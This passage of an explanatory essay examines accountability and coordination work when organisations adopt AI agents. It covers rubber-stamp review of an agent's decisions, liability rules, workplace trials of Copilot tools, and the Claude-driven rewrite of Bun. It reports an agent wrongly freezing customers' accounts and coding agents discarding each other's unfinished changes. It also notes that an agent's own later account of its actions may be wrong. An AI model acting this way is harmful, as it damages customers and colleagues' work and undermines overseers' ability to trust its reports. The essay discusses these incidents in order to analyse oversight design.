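A person's approval of an agent's work can hide a lack of real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a loan company whose agent wrongly froze customers' accounts after a reviewer had approved the freezes. The reviewer handled 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over an eight-hour day. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role in a system is to take the blame for failures they lack the authority or information to prevent. It argues that the company should answer for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. No court had yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

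Contracts can create the same problem by making a person responsible for work without ensuring that they have looked at it. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examined the published terms and documentation of coding agents. The terms for one feature of Cursor, a popular coding tool, make the user "solely responsible" for its effects. Cursor can also approve code changes itself, and the pages examined state no general requirement that a person approve them before they take effect.

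*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, a legal rule that makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. The aim is to prevent companies from using an agent's autonomy as an excuse. It also recommends that investigators rely on records made automatically during the work, because an agent's later explanation of its own actions may be wrong.

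Under such a rule, an injured patient would not have to find out whose mistake caused the harm. The publisher of a guideline would also have a reason to pay for whatever checks work best, whether people or programs do them. But the rule might discourage a small charity from publishing a useful guideline, and the four parties would still have to agree how to share the cost of a claim. They can do that in a contract, though the patient hasn't signed it and the charity may not have the money to pay.

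A law or contract helps keep doses correct only if the party that has to pay for an error can also prevent it. If the hospital is to answer for the dose limits, the contract should set aside enough hours for checking and let the clinical lead block publication. If the sponsor wants to launch before the clinical lead has finished, the charity can offer to answer for the limits itself. After reading that clause, the sponsor might accept a month's delay.

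## What happened to coordination work in organisations that adopted AI

Researchers have been tracking people who got AI tools at work since 2022, so we can compare some of the hopes that AI would reduce coordination work with what happened. Most of the evidence is about assistants that summarised an email or completed a line of code when asked. Agents that work for hours on their own are newer, and we have only a few accounts of how they affect teams.

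### How much time coordination takes

The best figures for office workers come from telemetry, the records that software keeps of when people open emails or join meetings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) collected these records from workers at 66 large firms. Before they had the study's AI tool, the workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in video meetings, which together make up about 42% of a 40-hour week. Regular Word users spent only 1.6 hours a week in the program.

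Not all of those 17 hours are coordination. Answering a customer's email may be the worker's main job, and the researchers couldn't read the messages to tell the difference. The email figure also includes gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, when the worker may have been doing something else. But the total leaves out phone calls, chat messages and talk in the corridor.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) counted the actions of about 50,000 people who maintain popular projects on GitHub, the website where most open-source software is developed. On average, 44% of a maintainer's actions were coding and 37% were project management, such as sorting bug reports, assigning tasks and reviewing other people's code. These percentages don't measure time, since closing a bug report can take a second and writing a piece of code can take all day.

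### Less email but just as many meetings

Dillon and colleagues collected their records for a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The firms gave Copilot to half of the study's 7,137 workers for six months between September 2023 and October 2024.

Workers with access to the AI tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without it. That average includes people who rarely used the tool. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they apparently had as much to discuss and dealt with it faster.

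People used Copilot most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose at just as many.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. If Copilot makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them and use up the time saved. Alternatively, workers may be able to change how they handle their own inboxes but need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. They favour the second explanation, which fits well with the finding that workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, since neither requires anyone else's agreement.

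If meetings are hard to change because colleagues have to agree, they should change more in teams where many people have Copilot. The trial found no such difference, but it could hardly test this, because even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users around them, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had access on average.

Documents with several authors normally took 12 days from creation to completion. Access to Copilot cut this by about 42 hours, while documents with a single author took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have helped people keep up with their co-authors' edits. The time saved on shared documents is the trial's clearest sign that joint work itself became easier, but the estimate is imprecise because fewer than half of the participants used Word regularly. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the trial.

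### More coding, more discussion

Hoffmann and colleagues studied a different product, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub gave it free to maintainers whose projects ranked high enough on a secret list. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so comparing them is close to running an experiment.

Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of the actions of those who qualified, and project management fell by 10 points. They also moved towards smaller projects, with about 17 fewer collaborators than the usual 22. The paper attributes this to them asking Copilot about problems they would once have taken to other people.

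The size of this effect is hard to believe. Qualifying for free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot by only 6.1 percentage points. If those extra users account for the whole effect, project management's share of their actions must have fallen by about 160 percentage points (10 / 0.061), which is impossible because it started at about 40%. Some of the effect may have come through colleagues on the same projects who also got Copilot free. Otherwise, something besides Copilot probably differed between the two groups.

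Even if individual programmers do less project management, their projects may need more of it. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, compared projects whose developers used GitHub Copilot with projects whose developers did not. Copilot projects gained 5.9% more code contributions, partly because more people took part. But getting a contribution into the shared code took 8% longer. More people discussed each other's code, and each of them said more.

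The delay grew most for contributions from occasional participants, who know less about the project. On balance, the projects still got more code merged on time. Projects that adopted Copilot may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

Both findings can be true. If the clinical lead uses an agent to draft twice as many recommendations, the lead will spend a larger share of the week writing, and the lawyer will have twice as many to read.

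### One person with AI against two people

A firm could also avoid some coordination by giving one person a job that used to need two. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested this with 791 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

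Individuals with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. Orrell's *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* reports that, in an earlier version of the paper, AI improved individuals' proposals by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift an average proposal above about 64% of those made without AI.

AI also did some of the work of combining technical and commercial expertise. Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. An agent might similarly remind the clinical lead of points a lawyer would raise, so that the first draft needs fewer corrections.

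But the participants only had to write a good proposal. To launch the product, the company would still need its researchers to agree that they could make it and its commercial staff to agree to sell it. The experiment measured the ideas that a colleague in a pair contributes, but not the colleague's ability to speak for a department.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded what people do differently with an AI partner. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures, much as a human partner could.

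| Compared with people who had a human partner, people with an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|
| Advertisements made per person | 50% more |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |

Communication increased, with people giving the agent more instructions but spending less effort on apologies, encouragement and small talk. In human pairs, people who chatted more about personal matters also produced more, whereas those who did so with an AI partner tended to produce worse advertisements.

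The 50% gain is per person. For every 100 advertisements that each member of a human pair made, a person with an agent made 150, but the pair together made 200, a third more than the person with an agent. Part of the gain per person may also have come from the rules. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, which takes time however good the partner is at the job, while a person with an agent didn't need the agent's approval to submit one.

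The advertisements made with AI had better text and worse pictures. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two kinds performed about equally well. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the agent made people more productive than they would have been by themselves. The participants were also strangers who had 40 minutes for the task and no later work to do together.

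### What people in teams noticed

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a team's habits change. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Xiao, Hu and colleagues interviewed 15 people at a company that assembles remote teams for software projects, and spoke to 10 of them again two years later (*AI Hasn’t Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, 2025).

In 2023, interviewees complained that they often learned too late that somebody had stopped contributing. On one project, a developer did nothing for an entire work cycle before anyone noticed. One manager treated too much quiet as a sign that something was wrong. The interviewees hoped for an AI coordinator that would detect when a team had gone quiet or fallen a week behind.

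By 2025, people at the company used AI mostly for their own coding, writing and documentation, and the problems with communication and missing work remained. The company had tried using AI to decide who should work together, but found that it couldn't judge how people would get on. An automatic note-taker recorded the meetings, yet people still sorted out misunderstandings by email and chat.

Colleagues did come to expect more of each other. One interviewee said that a feature that once took a day now took four hours, and that managers and teammates had raised their expectations to match. People also expected colleagues to say when they had used AI and to be able to explain the result. The interviewees were a small group from one company that was enthusiastic about AI. The second interviews also predate most of the agents discussed here, including those that chase replies and organise events,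 so they provide little evidence about whether AI could become the hoped-for coordinator.

In a larger study from September 2026, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues examined what people want from AI now that it is part of their routine. They interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534. They asked 732 respondents how important certain qualities were in a human colleague, and asked the other 802 about the same qualities in an AI.

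Respondents wanted AI to keep track of the work, give people information when they needed it and confirm that it had understood them. They disagreed about whether it should manage relations between people. More than a tenth rated it unimportant or harmful for an AI to build consensus, manage conflict, find agreements that suit both sides or facilitate a group. One thought that neither side in a dispute should trust an AI mediator to have "their best interests" at heart. Another pointed out that a win-win agreement is no use when somebody is wrong.

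In the interviews, Choudhuri and colleagues found that "facilitating people remained human work". That describes what participants did and wanted. It doesn't show that an AI would do the job badly, and the trials of the Habermas Machine suggest it wouldn't. But a mediator needs the parties' consent, so an agent that could settle the argument over a dose limit would be of little use if the lawyer refused to talk to it.

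AI had also created some new coordination work for these employees. One described "drifting off onto your own little island" during long sessions with AI. Another deliberately stopped from time to time to have a colleague check the direction of the work. When employees had sat together and asked each other for help, these checks happened unplanned.

### When fewer people do the work

AI assistants seem to have made some coordination quicker without removing much of it. AI could remove more of it by making each person so productive that a project needs fewer people. The best-documented example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code.

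Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose checks prevent many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the rewrite in 11 days, with Sumner supervising.

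Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns into Rust, and had Claude write the results into a guide. The agents tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions that caused it instead of correcting the code by hand.

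The agents still needed coordinating. Two minutes into the full run, they began using commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished changes. Sumner banned the commands and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. A manager with 64 programmers would also have had to explain the new rule, hear objections and check that everyone had read it. These agents also had less to agree on than the equal partners in CooperBench, because the guide and the workflow already specified who did what.

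Much of the human coordination disappeared. Nobody had to find a time for a meeting, cover for a colleague on leave or explain a half-finished file to a replacement. The speed also helped. In a year-long project, people leave, plans change and every urgent fix has to go into both the old version and the new one, but far less of this can happen in 11 days.

This is Sumner's own account, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The estimate of a year is a guess about a project that nobody attempted. The Rust version does seem to work in practice, since Willison (2026) found by 19 July that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was already running on it. Sumner also wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, before language models could help, so small teams are not entirely new.

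### The people who still have to agree

The port was unusually easy to coordinate because almost everyone wanted the same thing from it. The new Bun was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, and an existing test suite of about a million checks could show whether it did. Sumner therefore didn't have to ask users what Bun was for or which features to include. They had settled those questions over several years, and the tests recorded many of the answers.

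Even so, other people's needs affected the work. The rest of the Bun team would have to maintain the code, so Sumner had the agents stay close to the structure of the original and left a more natural Rust style for later. Developers download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and several hosting companies support it. If Sumner had also wanted to remove an old feature that one of those companies relied on, the two would have had to negotiate, whether one person or 50 had written the code. A larger team might have included someone who knew that the company used the feature.

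Suppose one person with an agent can replace the five people who would otherwise write the guideline. The hours are invented.

| | Five writers | One writer with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, or instructing the agent and checking its drafts | 400 hours | 40 hours |
| Coordination among the writers | 200 hours | 0 hours |
| Coordination with the charity, hospital, law firm and publisher | 60 hours | 60 hours |
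| Total | 660 hours | 100 hours |

Coordination falls from 260 hours to 60 but rises from 39% of the work to 60%, so the remaining writer may well feel that the job is mostly dealing with other people. If the charity uses the time saved to publish four guidelines instead of one, coordination takes 240 hours, almost as much as before. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the open-source projects that adopted Copilot, which received more contributions and spent longer discussing them.

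The 200 hours disappear because the writers spent them dividing the chapters, reconciling their definitions and chasing each other for drafts, which is unnecessary when there are no longer several writers. The other 60 hours go on agreeing the purpose and scope with organisations that want different things, and on getting their approval. An agent might shorten this by preparing questions and drafts, but the organisations would still have to agree.

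A lone writer can avoid those 60 hours too, by not consulting anyone. If the clinical lead publishes the guideline without showing it to a lawyer, nobody has to schedule a meeting or wait for comments, but the lawyers at the hospitals that are supposed to use it won't read it until after publication. If they object to the rule about a second nurse, the clinical lead will have to negotiate with each hospital separately or accept that some won't adopt the guideline.
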